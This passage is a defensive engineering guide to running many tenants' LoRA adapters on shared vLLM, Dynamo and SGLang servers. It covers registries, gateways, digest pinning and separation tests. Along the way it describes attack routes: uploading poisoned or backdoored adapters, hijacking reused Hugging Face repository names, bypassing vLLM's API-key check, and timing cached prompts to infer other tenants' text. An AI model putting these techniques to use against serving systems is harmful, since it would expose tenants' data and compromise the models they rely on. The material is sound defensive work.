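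Unless another part of the server rejects names that are file paths, a tenant could upload a poisoned adapter and then request it by its quarantine path before the admission gate has examined it. The resolver's check of the configuration file doesn't prevent this, because whoever uploads an adapter writes that file. File permissions prevent it if the server's account can't read the quarantine directory. A gateway that accepts only letters, digits and hyphens in names would also block it.

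vLLM's Hugging Face resolver is stricter about names. The operator lists the permitted repositories, and the adapter name in a request must begin with one of them. The resolver accepts only folders in that repository that contain an adapter configuration, so a request can't use ".." to reach a folder outside it. But the resolver still downloads whatever version is current, and it logs a warning at startup that it is not meant for production.

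If an operator enables several resolvers, vLLM tries them in order until one succeeds, so an adapter from one source can replace an adapter with the same name from another. For example, "acme/sql-lora/v3" could be the folder v3 in the Hugging Face repository acme/sql-lora, or the local directory /srv/adapters/acme/sql-lora/v3. If the server tries the local directory first, anyone who can create a directory there can replace the repository's adapter. The repository's version can also replace an approved local adapter by accident. If the local disk fails to mount, the server will download the repository's version, and the client won't see an error.

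The result also lasts, because vLLM keeps loaded adapters in a single table keyed by name and doesn't call the resolvers again for a name in that table. Two servers with identical settings can therefore use different adapters under the same name if the disk was available when the first server loaded its adapter but missing when the second one did. The simplest solution is to enable only one resolver.

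That table is also why a resolver can't decide which tenants may use an adapter. The resolver receives the names of the base model and the adapter, but not the tenant. Even if the adapter's name included the tenant, the check would run only on the first request, and after that the adapter would be available to every client that knew its name. The check has to run on every request, before the request reaches vLLM.

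### The S3 example

vLLM's documentation includes a short sample resolver for S3 storage. The operator writes two templates, one for the location in S3 and one for the local copy, and the resolver puts the requested name into both. An operator might write:

```
S3_PATH_TEMPLATE=company-adapters/{lora_name}
LOCAL_PATH_TEMPLATE=/srv/cache/{lora_name}
```

If tenant B requests "tenant-a/sql", the resolver downloads company-adapters/tenant-a/sql and the server applies tenant A's adapter to tenant B's prompt. S3 permissions don't prevent this, because the server downloads every adapter with its own credentials, which must cover all tenants.

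The same name can also mean different things in the two templates. S3 treats two dots as ordinary characters, while the local file system treats them as the parent directory. Someone who could store a file in S3 under a name containing them might get the server to write it outside /srv/cache. The sample also doesn't check the downloaded files against a digest.

The resolver is only a demonstration, and two changes would make it much safer. The operator's gateway, not the client, should supply the name that goes into the templates, and that name should be the adapter's digest. After the download, the resolver should hash the files and refuse the adapter if the hash doesn't match the name.

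### Dynamo's administrative port

In NVIDIA's example, Dynamo takes prompts on port 8000 and loading requests on port 9090. Only a loading request can contain the address of an adapter's files, and the loading port is off by default.

When prompts and loading requests use separate ports, an ordinary firewall can open port 8000 to the gateway and port 9090 to administrators. It can't separate them this way in vLLM, which accepts both on the same port.

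Dynamo doesn't decide which tenant may use an adapter name, so it still needs a gateway in front. It also needs a separate digest check, because the code in Docs.rs' *dynamo-llm 1.1.0* accepts a cached adapter if the configuration file and one weight file exist, and the weight file may even be a .bin. This check can't detect a file altered since the download.

### Public repository names can change owners

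A Hugging Face repository name, such as acme/sql-lora, consists of an account name and a model name. If the account is deleted, someone else can register its name, so the repository name is not a permanent identifier. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, describes how an attacker can exploit this.

In the simplest case, an author deletes the account acme. An attacker registers the name, creates a repository called sql-lora and uploads a poisoned adapter. Every program that still downloads acme/sql-lora gets the attacker's files.

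In another case, the author transfers the repository to a new owner before deleting the account. Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. SC Media reports that the redirect stops if someone else registers the deleted account's name and uploads a model under the old repository name. The switch to the attacker's model may cause no interruption, so users are less likely to notice it.

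Unit 42's researchers registered several abandoned names and showed they could use them to deliver a program that gives remote control of the victim's machine. They also found abandoned models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. According to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, thousands of open-source projects refer to models in this vulnerable way. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but believes anyone who downloads models by name alone is still at risk.

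A server that accepts only safetensors files would reject the malicious code in these demonstrations, but not poisoned weights. The list of permitted repositories in vLLM's Hugging Face resolver wouldn't stop poisoned weights either, because it identifies repositories by name, and whoever takes over a name inherits its permission.

The remedy OODA Loop reports is to request a specific commit and keep a copy in trusted storage. A request for the old commit ID fails instead of returning the attacker's adapter. Trusted storage is better for a running server, which then doesn't need the public repository. The operator uses the repository's name once, to fetch the adapter for the admission gate, and identifies the adapter by its digest after that.

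### The registry record and the lookup

The registry's record for an adapter version must list who may use the adapter and which files it consists of. The digests in this example are invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Tenant A | Limits who can find the record |
| Alias | sql-lora | The name that clients send |
| Version | 3 | Lets people refer to it |
| Adapter digest | b7e0... | Identifies the exact files |
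| Base digest | 4f1c... | Identifies the base model it may run on |
| Architecture | LlamaForCausalLM, rank 16, bf16 | Helps to find a suitable server |
| Signer | Tenant A's training workflow | Finds related adapters after an incident |
| Test result | 482 of 500, with the digest of the test set | Shows what the approval was based on |
| Status | Active | Decides whether clients may use it now |

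Each tenant has its own aliases, so two tenants can both use the alias sql-lora for different adapters. If the operator offers one adapter to many tenants, each tenant gets a record with the same adapter digest. An alias can have only one active version at a time.

The operator's signature should cover the tenant and the alias as well as the digests. Otherwise, someone who can edit the database could point tenant A's alias at an adapter the operator approved for tenant B, and every signature and digest would still be valid.

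The lookup runs in the gateway, the program that receives all client requests:

```
choose_adapter(request):
    tenant = tenant_for(request.credential)
    if no such tenant:
        refuse 401 "invalid credential"

    alias = request.model
    record = none
    if alias has at most 40 characters, all a-z, 0-9 or hyphen:
        record = registry.find_active(tenant, alias)
    if no record:
        log tenant and alias
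        refuse 404 "model not found"

    server = one with record.base_digest
             that has loaded record.adapter_digest
    if no such server:
        alert the operator
        refuse 503 "temporarily unavailable"

    request.model = record.adapter_digest
    send request to server
```

The server must identify the tenant from the credential, such as a key or a signed login token, and never from a field the client fills in, because a client could enter another tenant's name there. The server uses the "model" field only as a search term within that tenant's records, so a path or repository address in that field finds nothing.

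The gateway replaces the alias with the adapter's digest before it forwards the request. Each adapter's name in vLLM can therefore refer to only one set of files, and two tenants' aliases can't collide inside the server. The lookup relies on the loading program having verified the files, because hashing an adapter for every prompt would be wasteful.

If the alias is unknown, the gateway must refuse the request rather than fall back to the base model. The base model would still answer fluently, so a client that relies on the adapter to filter dangerous prompts would not notice that the filter was missing.

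### One alias, two tenants

Suppose a client sends a prompt with "sql-lora" in the "model" field. Its key belongs to tenant A, and the registry lookup for that tenant and name returns version 3, with adapter digest b7e0... and base digest 4f1c.... The gateway picks a server that runs this base model and has this adapter loaded, changes the "model" field to the adapter's digest and forwards the request. The server's reply normally repeats the "model" field, so the gateway changes the digest back to "sql-lora" before it returns the answer.

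Tenant B has no adapter with that alias. Its client sends the same request with tenant B's key, then one for a name that nobody uses.

| Request | Registry finds | Client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant A, sql-lora | Version 3 | The answer |
| Tenant B, sql-lora | Nothing | 404 "model not found" |
| Tenant B, qqqq | Nothing | 404 "model not found" |

The lookup searches only tenant B's records, so a request for another tenant's adapter goes through the same steps, and takes about the same time, as a request for one that doesn't exist. Tenant B therefore can't tell whether another tenant has an adapter called sql-lora. A reply such as "access denied" would confirm that the alias exists, and aliases can reveal a customer's name or an unannounced project. The operator can still detect guessing later by comparing the log of failed requests with the full list of aliases.

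Other parts of the server can reveal which adapters other tenants have. vLLM's /v1/models endpoint lists every loaded adapter, and its "root" field shows where the files are. The gateway should block this endpoint and build each tenant's list from the registry. If tenant B tried to register the alias sql-lora and got the reply "name already taken", it would also learn that another tenant had that alias. Giving each tenant a separate set of aliases avoids this.

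According to OSV's *vLLM*, vLLM versions before 0.26.0 answered some malformed requests with error messages that revealed internal details, including file paths and the name of the account running the server. The sender didn't need a key. The gateway should check that each request is well formed and replace the server's error messages with its own.

### Loading at start-up or through a control service

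If the set of adapters rarely changes, the operator can load all of them when the server starts and leave runtime loading off. Red Hat recommends this for production and gives an example:

```
--enable-lora
--lora-modules approved-adapter=/mnt/adapters/approved-v1.2.3
```

A comment in Red Hat's version calls the path "digest-pinned", but the path contains only a version number, and vLLM doesn't check the files against a digest. A start-up script has to do that check first. It can read the list of active adapters from the registry, verify each one and write the option with digests for both the names and the directories.

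If adapters change during the day, the operator can run its own small, private control service to load them. When the registry gains an active record, the service verifies the operator's signature, makes a protected copy of the files and checks their digest. It then calls the server's loading endpoint with the digest as the adapter's name, and tells the gateway which servers have the adapter. The service takes instructions only from the registry, so clients cannot give it a path.

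AIBrix, an open-source system for running language models on Kubernetes, has a component of this kind. According to AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, an administrator writes a record with the adapter's name, its base model and the address of its files. A controller then selects servers and loads the adapter. If loading fails, the controller retries up to five times, waiting 5 seconds at first and doubling the wait each time, before it tries another server. These retries are useful because a home-made control service has to handle the same failures.

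AIBrix needs a few additions on a shared server:

- The sample record gives a Hugging Face repository without a commit or digest. The operator should use the address of a verified copy instead.
- The sample turns on runtime loading and makes vLLM listen on all network interfaces, so other programs on the network may be able to load adapters too.
- AIBrix creates a Kubernetes Service with the same name as the adapter. Kubernetes allows 63 characters in such a name, one fewer than a SHA-256 digest has, so the operator has to shorten the digest.

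### Network rules and deployment policies

vLLM's security guide advises operators to restrict the loading endpoints to trusted administrators and to put the server behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests first and forwards only some of them. The proxy should have a list of permitted addresses and block the rest. A gateway for chat needs to forward only /v1/chat/completions, and perhaps /v1/completions.

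A list of forbidden addresses would be harder to maintain because, besides the loading endpoint, vLLM has endpoints that pause the server, cancel other people's requests or replace the model's weights, and plugins can add more.

Red Hat describes four controls for Kubernetes. Three rely on products it sells, but the fourth, a network rule, is a standard Kubernetes feature. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and the containers in a pod share a network address.

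| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Build policy | Flags container images whose build file mentions the runtime loading variable | A variable that someone sets later, at deployment |
| Deployment policy | Stops a server that has the variable from running | Namespaces (groups of resources) without a certain label |
| Network rule | Lets only certain pods reach vLLM's port | The difference between a prompt and a loading request |
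| Fleet policy | Looks for the variable in every cluster | Servers declared in other ways than the one kind of record the sample names |

The deployment policy blocks any value of the variable, even 0, although Red Hat's checklist allows 0. Leaving the variable out satisfies both. The fleet policy only reports violations until the operator changes its setting from "inform" to "enforce". AIBrix and custom resolvers need the variable, so an operator who uses either can't apply these policies to every server. Servers that need it should have their own namespace with a documented exception.

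Red Hat's sample network rule admits the gateway's pods, but also every pod in the namespace redhat-ods-applications. Contrary to Red Hat's claims, the rule does not stop a compromised sidecar (a helper container in the same pod) and usually does not stop a developer who uses Kubernetes' port forwarding. Such rules filter traffic that enters a pod from outside, but a sidecar is already inside, and port forwarding enters through Kubernetes' own agent on the machine. The operator has to limit port forwarding through user permissions.

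The sample also covers only incoming traffic. A second rule should stop the server from opening connections to the internet, so that it can't download an adapter from a public repository even if someone asks it to.

If the gateway and the control service both connect to vLLM's single port, an attacker who takes over the gateway can load adapters. The operator can prevent this by copying Dynamo's design. vLLM listens only inside its pod, and a small proxy in the same pod forwards prompts from one port and loading requests from another. The network rule then lets the gateway connect to the first port and the control service to the second.

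### Why an API key is not enough

vLLM can require an API key, a secret text that clients send with each request. The key is the same for prompts and for loading adapters. On a server with runtime loading, every client that can send a prompt can therefore also load an adapter. AIBrix's controller needs the key as well, and its sample stores it as plain text in the adapter's record, where anyone who can read the record can copy it.

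vLLM also checks the key only for addresses that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. Someone without a key can still send prompts through /invocations, an endpoint for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker, or replace weights through /update_weights if that endpoint is available.

In June 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed that attackers could bypass the key check even where it applied (CVE-2026-48746). The project's advisory lists versions from 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0 as affected (GitHub, *vLLM*, 2026). The security firm X41 D-Sec found the flaw while auditing source code.

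The server used the real path to route requests, but its key check used a path taken from a complete web address. A library had rebuilt that address by joining the request's Host header and the real path. The Host header should contain only the server's name, but the client writes it, and neither the library nor the web server rejected characters such as "/" and "?". An attacker could use these characters to make the path in the key check differ from the one used for routing.

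| Part of the server | Path it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Key check | One that the attacker made up, outside /v1 | Doesn't ask for a key |
| Routing | /v1/chat/completions | Processes the prompt |

MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.1 out of 10 and notes that a working attack is public and easy to automate. It lists no effect on integrity, meaning that an attacker can't change anything on the server. That seems too optimistic for a server with runtime loading, because the loading endpoint also begins with /v1 and has the same key check, so the attacker should have been able to load adapters too.

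Servers behind nginx, or another web server that follows the standard for Host headers, were not affected, because the web server rejects such requests before they reach vLLM. OSTIF, which arranges security audits of open-source software, warns that the flaw affects many other Python programs, including LiteLLM. Operators often use LiteLLM as a gateway in front of vLLM, where it could have had the same weakness if clients connected to it directly. OSTIF points to a free scanner, run by X41 D-Sec and two other firms, that tests whether a server is vulnerable.

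Another flaw in the key check let an attacker find a valid key one character at a time by timing many replies. According to OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to timing attack at bearer auth*, the comparison took longer the more characters at the start of a guess were correct.

Operators should update vLLM and keep the key, since keeping it takes no extra effort and stops casual misuse. But the network rules, the proxy's list of addresses and the gateway's tenant check should work even if the key check fails.

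### The cost of fixed loading with thousands of adapters

Loading adapters at start-up is safest because it leaves no loading endpoint to attack. The extra work it creates depends more on how often the adapters change than on how many there are.

A server that reads 2 GB per second can read 5,000 adapters of 35 MB each, or 175 GB in total, in about 88 seconds. That is not much longer than it needs for a 140 GB base model. The adapters don't all have to stay in memory, since vLLM can reread them from disk when needed. Anyscale suggests sending a one-token request to important adapters in advance so that the first real user doesn't have to wait.

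Suppose each of the 5,000 adapters gets a new version once a month, which makes about 167 changes a day. If a restart takes five minutes and the operator restarts 20 servers two at a time, a full round takes 50 minutes, with a tenth of capacity offline throughout. Restarting for every change would take 139 hours per day. One round each night is easy, but tenants would wait an average of 12 hours for a new version.

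Many businesses can accept that delay, especially if behavioural tests already run overnight. In an emergency, the gateway can refuse an alias as soon as its status in the registry changes, without waiting for the restart to unload the adapter. A business that promises customers their new adapter within minutes needs the control service instead, with its extra network rules and another program to maintain.

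An operator can also divide the servers into two groups. Adapters that can call tools or that filter other tenants' prompts would do the most damage if someone replaced them, and they probably change less often than the rest, so they can go on servers with runtime loading switched off. A control service can manage ordinary text adapters on the other servers. Some hardware will sit idle because the two groups cannot share spare capacity.

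## Keeping tenants' adapters apart inside the server

The server can apply the wrong adapter even when the gateway looks up the right one. vLLM uses a numeric ID to find an adapter's weights, but uses the adapter's name to compare adapters and to find cached results for a prompt. If two adapters share an ID or a name, one tenant's request can run with another tenant's weights without raising an error.

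### Two labels for one adapter

vLLM describes the adapter for each request in an object called LoRARequest, which holds a name, an integer ID and the path to the files. According to a comment in vLLM's source code, the ID must be globally unique for a given adapter, but vLLM doesn't currently enforce this. The code checks only that the ID is at least 1 and that the path isn't empty.

| Part of vLLM | Label it uses |
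|---|---|
| Comparison of two LoRARequest objects | Name |
| Store of loaded weights | ID |
| Stored results for earlier prompts | Name |

vLLM's web server keeps one table of adapters by name. If two tenants each have an adapter called "support" and no gateway replaces the names with digests, both tenants get whichever one is in the table.

If a Python program calls vLLM directly and creates two LoRARequest objects named "support" with different IDs and paths, vLLM treats them as equal. These objects are designed to be usable in Python sets, which keep only one of several equal items. vLLM will therefore probably sometimes load only one of the two adapters and run the other tenant's request with the wrong weights or with none. This is an inference from the comparison rule, and the outcome depends on how the rest of the server handles the batch.

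Now suppose tenant A's "billing" and tenant B's "legal" both have the ID 7. Before loading an adapter, vLLM's worker checks whether its ID is already in the list of loaded adapters. If it is, the worker normally doesn't read the new files. vLLM's model manager has the same rule, and only marks the existing adapter as recently used. Reading the two pieces of code together suggests this sequence:

| Event | Weights stored under ID 7 | Result |
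|---|---|---|
| A sends a request | A's | Correct |
| B sends a request | A's | B gets A's adapter |
| The server removes ID 7 to make room | None | |
| B sends a request | B's | Correct |
| A sends a request | B's | A gets B's adapter |

The fault is intermittent and moves from one tenant to the other, so someone who investigates tenant B's complaint an hour later may find nothing wrong.

### The chance that two IDs collide

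A simple way to get an ID is to hash the adapter's name. If there are n adapters and N possible IDs, the chance that at least two adapters share one is about

1 − e^(−n(n−1)/2N)

If 10,000 adapters have uniformly random 32-bit IDs, the chance that at least two share an ID is about 1.2%. There are 49,995,000 pairs of adapters and 4,294,967,296 possible IDs, so the probability is approximately 1 − e^(−0.0116).

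| Adapters | 31-bit IDs | 32-bit IDs | 63-bit IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.01% | Negligible |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1 in 184 billion |
| 100,000 | 90% | 69% | 1 in 1.8 billion |

Short IDs occur in practice. An older version of NVIDIA's Dynamo documentation shows a sample adapter with the ID 1207343256, which fits in 31 bits. A collision does harm only if both adapters run on the same server, so spreading adapters over many servers lowers the risk.

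These figures assume nobody is trying to cause a collision. A tenant who can choose names freely, and knows the hash function and another tenant's adapter name, can search for a name with the same ID. For 32-bit IDs, this takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or 43 seconds at 100 million attempts per second. For 63-bit IDs, it takes about 2,900 years at the same rate, though using many GPUs could shorten that considerably.

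### Python's hash and IDs from the registry

Python's built-in hash function also gives different results in different processes: hash("support") returns the same number throughout one process but a different one in the next. This happens because each process normally picks a random seed for hashing text when it starts, so that attackers can't prepare inputs that slow it down. If two processes each compute the ID for the same adapter, their IDs will differ, and both will change after a restart. A command to unload an adapter by ID could then miss it or, rarely, remove another one.

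vLLM's LoRARequest objects also use this function, but only to organise sets and dictionaries inside a process, where the random seed does no harm. Setting the environment variable PYTHONHASHSEED to a fixed value makes the numbers agree between processes, but gives up the protection and leaves the collisions.

vLLM-Omni, a companion project for models that also handle images and sound, avoids the random seed. Its helper function derives a 63-bit ID from the adapter's path, which, as vLLM's documentation explains, gives the same result in every process. A path can later lead to different files, so this works best with directories named after the adapters' digests.

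The registry is the safest source of IDs. Its database can give each new adapter version the next whole number, refuse duplicates and never reuse a number. A custom resolver can read the number from the adapter's record and put it in the LoRARequest. vLLM's example of a loading request has no ID field, so an operator who uses the loading endpoint has to let vLLM assign the IDs. The digest in the name field then keeps names unique, and the test at the end of this section can check the rest.

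### Why stored prompts belong to one adapter

When a model processes a prompt, each attention layer computes two rows of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The server stores them because the model uses them again for every token it generates. A prefix cache keeps them after the reply is finished, so if a later request begins with the same text, the server can reuse them instead of computing them again.

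The keys and values depend on the weights as well as the text. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, write the key as X(W + Δ), where X is the layer's input, W the base weights and Δ the adapter's change. Take a token with the input (1, 2) and these invented weights:

| Model | Weights for the key | Stored key |
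|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| With adapter A | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 3) |
| With adapter B | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (3, 2) |

If the server reused adapter A's row for a request to adapter B, the model would continue from a prompt that A had processed, without raising an error. Adapters that change only the feed-forward layers have the same problem, because those layers change the input to the next attention layer.

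### The key that vLLM and Dynamo use

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of tokens and stores only full blocks. It finds each block by a hash of three things: the hash of the block before it, the tokens in the block, and any extra values that must match. With 16-token blocks, a 40-token prompt gives two stored blocks, and the server recomputes the last eight tokens each time. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 for these hashes by default, so accidental collisions between blocks aren't a practical concern.

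Descriptions of the extra values differ. vLLM's design document mentions "LoRA IDs", and Li, Greenewald and colleagues refer to an internal adapter ID. In vLLM's current source code, the function `_gen_lora_extra_hash_keys` supplies this value. It returns the adapter's name, or nothing if the request is for the base model, and includes neither the integer ID nor a digest of the adapter's files.

Dynamo also uses the name. Its router sends a request to a server that already holds matching blocks, so it needs block hashes of its own. According to NVIDIA, when Dynamo runs on top of vLLM, it mixes the adapter's name into each block's hash, so that blocks from adapter A never match those from adapter B or the base model. docs.rs' *Crate dynamo_kv_hashing* describes the calculation in Dynamo's hashing library:

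1. The library combines the adapter's name with an optional extra value, called a salt, and hashes them to a 64-bit number.
2. It uses this number as the seed for hashing the tokens of every block in the request.
3. It chains the block hashes together, so that each position also depends on everything before it.

The hash function here is XXH3, which is fast but not designed to resist deliberate collisions. If only the router uses the result, a collision sends a request to a less suitable server and adds some delay. A collision would matter more in a component that used the same hash to decide which stored rows to reuse.

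A name is a weaker cache key than a digest because it stays the same when the adapter's files change. Two adapters called "support", or two versions of one adapter, can match each other's cached blocks, so an update can leave stale results behind. An operator can switch to digests without modifying vLLM by having the gateway replace each alias with the adapter's digest, which vLLM's cache then uses automatically.

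Some operators share one external cache among several model servers. Its key should also include the base model's digest, since two servers may run different base models. The servers must also compute hashes the same way. LMCache's *KV Cache Events* tells users with more than one vLLM worker to choose a non-default hash algorithm. With the default, the workers produce different hashes, probably because of Python's random seed.

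### What response times can reveal

If an operator offers one adapter to many tenants, those tenants share cached blocks even when the cache is separated by adapter. The results are correct because the weights are the same, but a fast reply reveals that someone recently sent the same opening text.

For example, a tenant could send "Draft a dismissal letter for", followed by an employee's name and some standard wording, and measure the time until the first token. If the server answers unusually fast, another tenant has probably sent that text. The tenant has to guess a whole block exactly, so this works best on standard documents with one unknown detail. Each guess enters the cache, so the tenant can't usefully repeat it until the server removes it from the cache. Requests for the base model have the same weakness.

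In some speed tests by Li, Greenewald and colleagues, which did not include attacks, the first token arrived more than 100 times sooner when the server reused stored blocks than when it recomputed them. A short prompt on a busy server would give an attacker a much weaker signal.

vLLM lets a request include a salt, which becomes part of the block's hash. The gateway should add a secret random salt for each tenant and overwrite any salt the client sends. Tenants then no longer share blocks, even for the same adapter. The cost is that the server has to process a common system prompt once per tenant, which is usually acceptable for confidential work.

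Activated LoRA is an exception to the rule that adapters can't share blocks with the base model. Such an adapter changes the weights only for tokens after a certain marker in the prompt. Tokens before the marker have the same keys and values as in the base model, so Li, Greenewald and colleagues leave the adapter out of the hash for that part. This cut total response time by a factor of up to 58. But it also lets tenants with different Activated LoRA adapters share blocks with each other, so they need the salt.

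### One tenant using up the server

A tenant can also disrupt others without reading or changing anything of theirs. CVE-2026-10300, a flaw in SGLang published in June 2026, let a client stop the whole server with ordinary requests.

SGLang limits the number of different adapters in one batch, to 8 by default, and counts requests for the base model as one more adapter. *SGLang Project (sgl-project) SGLang 0.5.10.post1 Reachable Assertion* (Zyz3366, 2026), the original report of the flaw, explains that the scheduler didn't apply this limit when it put a batch together, so one batch could contain requests for eight adapters and the base model, for a total of nine. A later assert statement checked the number and failed, which ended the scheduler's process. The server then stopped responding until someone restarted it. In a default installation, the attacker didn't need a key.

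NVD's *CVE-2026-10300 Detail* (2026) confirms the type of flaw and the file, lora_manager.py, but lists the affected function as unknown, so Zyz3366 is the only source for the account of the scheduler. NVD's page gives a severity of 2.9 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) gives 3.7. Both scores are low because they rate the attack as difficult, with no data exposed and only a limited effect on availability. That availability rating is hard to reconcile with a server that stays down until it is restarted, because an outage on a shared server affects every tenant.

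GitLab lists all versions up to 0.5.10.post1 as affected and still listed no fix in mid-August 2026. An operator can check a newer version by sending one more adapter than the limit to a test server. Until a fix is confirmed, the gateway can keep the number of different adapters in use at once on each server within the limit, counting the base model as one. Running Python in optimised mode would remove the assert, but the oversized batch would still run, possibly with the wrong weights.

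According to SGLang's current documentation, requests for additional adapters wait until a place is free. This keeps the server running, but one tenant can still make the others wait. The operator needs limits on several resources:

| Resource | Limit | Where to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The highest rank that approved adapters need | Server and admission gate |
| File size | The size expected for the rank and layers | Admission gate |
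| Adapters in main memory | What fits with some to spare | Server |
| Adapters in progress per tenant | A share of the places on the GPU | Gateway |
| Loads per minute per tenant | A little above normal use | Control service or gateway |

Allowing one tenant a rank-64 adapter reduces the space for every tenant's prompts, because the server reserves GPU memory in each adapter slot for the largest adapter it may have to hold. An adapter for all seven main matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes up 84 MB at rank 16 and 336 MB at rank 64. With eight slots, raising the limit from 16 to 64 takes about 2 GB more, which could otherwise store the keys and values of some 15,000 tokens.

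The loading rate needs a limit because a tenant can push out everyone else's adapters by using many of its own. If a server holds eight adapters and makes room by removing the least recently used one, a tenant that cycles through nine will always need the one just removed, so every request causes a load. Reading an 84 MB adapter from disk at 2 GB per second takes 42 milliseconds, longer than a typical generation step. Requests for made-up adapter names also cause work if vLLM has a resolver that searches for them, but the gateway's registry lookup stops these requests first.

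SGLang can pin chosen adapters, which keeps them permanently on the GPU. It always leaves at least one slot unpinned, but if seven of eight are pinned, all other adapters and the base model have to take turns in the last one, so only the operator should be able to pin adapters. The lora_drain_wait_threshold setting lets the scheduler phase out a running, unpinned adapter when other tenants have waited too long. It is off by default and doesn't guarantee a maximum wait.

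### A test for separation

An operator can test separation with one adapter, test-a, that always answers ALPHA and another, test-b, that always answers BRAVO. Both should have the same rank and cover the same layers, so that a mix-up can't cause a shape error. They should run on an isolated copy of the production server, with the same software version and the prefix cache on.

```
prompt   = one fixed text of about 200 tokens
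expected = {test-a: "ALPHA", test-b: "BRAVO"}

repeat 100 times:
    send 20 requests at once, 10 to each adapter,
        in random order, all with the same prompt
    for each reply:
        if reply != expected[adapter]:   fail
    unload both adapters
    load them again in random order
```

The first run should allow at least two adapters on the GPU, so that both can be in the same batch. For the second run, the operator sets vLLM's --max-loras and --max-cpu-loras to 1 and skips the unloading step, so the server must remove one adapter whenever it switches to the other. Including base-model requests in both runs shows whether an adapter affects requests that should not use one.

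A single wrong answer is a failure. If all 2,000 replies in a run are correct, the error rate under these conditions is probably below 0.15%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The pattern of errors helps to find the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One adapter gives the other's answer until the server removes it | Shared ID |
| Errors only when both adapters are in one batch | Rows assigned to the wrong adapter |
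| An ordinary answer instead of ALPHA or BRAVO | The server didn't apply the adapter |
| The base model answers ALPHA or BRAVO | Rows assigned to the wrong adapter, or merged weights |

Fixed answers may not reveal a mix-up in the prefix cache. If test-b continues from rows cached for test-a, its own weights still act on the last tokens of the prompt and may be strong enough to produce BRAVO. The operator should also record the probabilities of the first few tokens, once with the prefix cache off, and once with it on after the other adapter has processed the same prompt. Small differences are normal, but large ones suggest the server reused the wrong rows.

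The operator should also confirm that the test can fail. A short Python program can give both adapters the same ID, send a request to each and compare the answers. If the reading of vLLM's code above is right, both requests will return ALPHA when test-a loads first. A second program can give the adapters the same name and different IDs. The test takes a few minutes, so it can run after every software update. Searching the list of IDs for duplicates will find accidental collisions among thousands of hashed IDs, which this test would miss.

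## Replacing and withdrawing adapters

Naming each adapter by its digest keeps tenants apart only while a name always refers to the same files. But authors retrain adapters, publishers release new base models, and testers sometimes discover that an approved adapter is poisoned.

### A new version for every update

An update should go through the admission gate as a new version with its own digest, even if the author changed one number in the configuration, because the old tests and signatures apply only to the old files. Suppose tenant A's alias sql-lora points to version 3, with digest b7e0..., and version 4 has just passed the gate with digest d83a...:

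1. The control service loads version 4 under its digest, next to version 3.
2. When enough servers have it, the registry makes version 4 the alias's active version in a single database transaction.
3. The gateway sends new requests to d83a.... Requests in progress finish on b7e0..., because the gateway replaced their alias before the change.
4. After the last of those replies, the control service unloads version 3.

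Holding two 35 MB adapters for a few minutes takes very little memory. vLLM also keeps their cached prompts separate because the versions have different names. If version 4 produces poor answers, the operator can move the alias back to version 3, provided version 3 is still approved.

NVIDIA's example for Dynamo includes "v1" in both the adapter's name and its storage address. Such a label is easy to read but, unlike a digest, doesn't identify the exact contents of the files.

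### Swapping weights with load_inplace

vLLM can also replace an adapter without changing its name. A loading request with load_inplace set to true puts new weights behind an existing name. According to vLLM's documentation, the option commonly serves reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and a trainer keeps adjusting the adapter. The worker code of vLLM 0.14.0 doesn't have the option, while version 0.15.0 has it, off by default.

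The server keeps the adapter's integer ID and reads the new files before it removes the old weights, so a broken file leaves the old adapter in service. The swap happens in a loop that does one thing at a time, so a single generation step should never mix two versions, but a reply can, and nobody has tested this. For example, if a reply is 200 tokens long when the swap happens, the server will probably compute token 201 with the new weights, using keys and values from the old ones.

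The vLLM 0.22.0 code also saves the load_inplace setting with the adapter's entry and reuses that entry for later requests. The worker code rereads the adapter's files whenever the setting is true, apparently each time it prepares a batch with that adapter. If so, replies would be slower, and anyone who changed the files later would change the running adapter without sending a loading request. To check, an operator can load a harmless adapter in place on a test server, overwrite its files with another harmless adapter and see whether the answers change.

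Without the option, vLLM refuses to load an adapter under a name already in use. This prevents accidental replacement but not attacks, because someone who can reach the loading endpoint can usually reach the unloading endpoint too.

### Cached prompts after a swap

vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* warns that block hashes do not cover the weights, and the loading code in version 0.22.0 doesn't clear the prefix cache. The old adapter's cached blocks therefore stay usable after a swap, or after someone unloads it and loads another under the same name.

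For example, a 1,000-token system prompt fills 62 blocks of 16 tokens, so the cached keys and values for 992 of its tokens can come from the old weights. vLLM discards the least recently used blocks first, and a prompt that begins every request is always recently used, so its old blocks could stay in the cache until the server restarts. If the operator had swapped out a poisoned adapter this way, the poisoned adapter's keys and values would still influence the clean adapter's replies. No published work seems to measure how much of a backdoor would survive.

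To avoid stale blocks, the operator can pause the server, clear its cache, swap the weights and resume. vLLM has three ways to pause:

| Mode | Requests in progress | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| abort | Stop at once and return partial text | Get error 503 |
| wait | Running ones finish; queued ones run after the pause | Get error 503 |
| keep | Freeze, then continue with the new weights | Wait in the queue |

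The "wait" mode is the cleanest, because no reply mixes old and new weights. But a pause interrupts service for every tenant on the server, and clearing the cache makes the server process everyone's prompts again. With several independent servers behind a load balancer, the operator has to pause each one separately.

The May 2026 documentation of vLLM's pause endpoint marks the clear_cache option as deprecated and ignored in "keep" mode, but the newer guide describes it as working in that mode.

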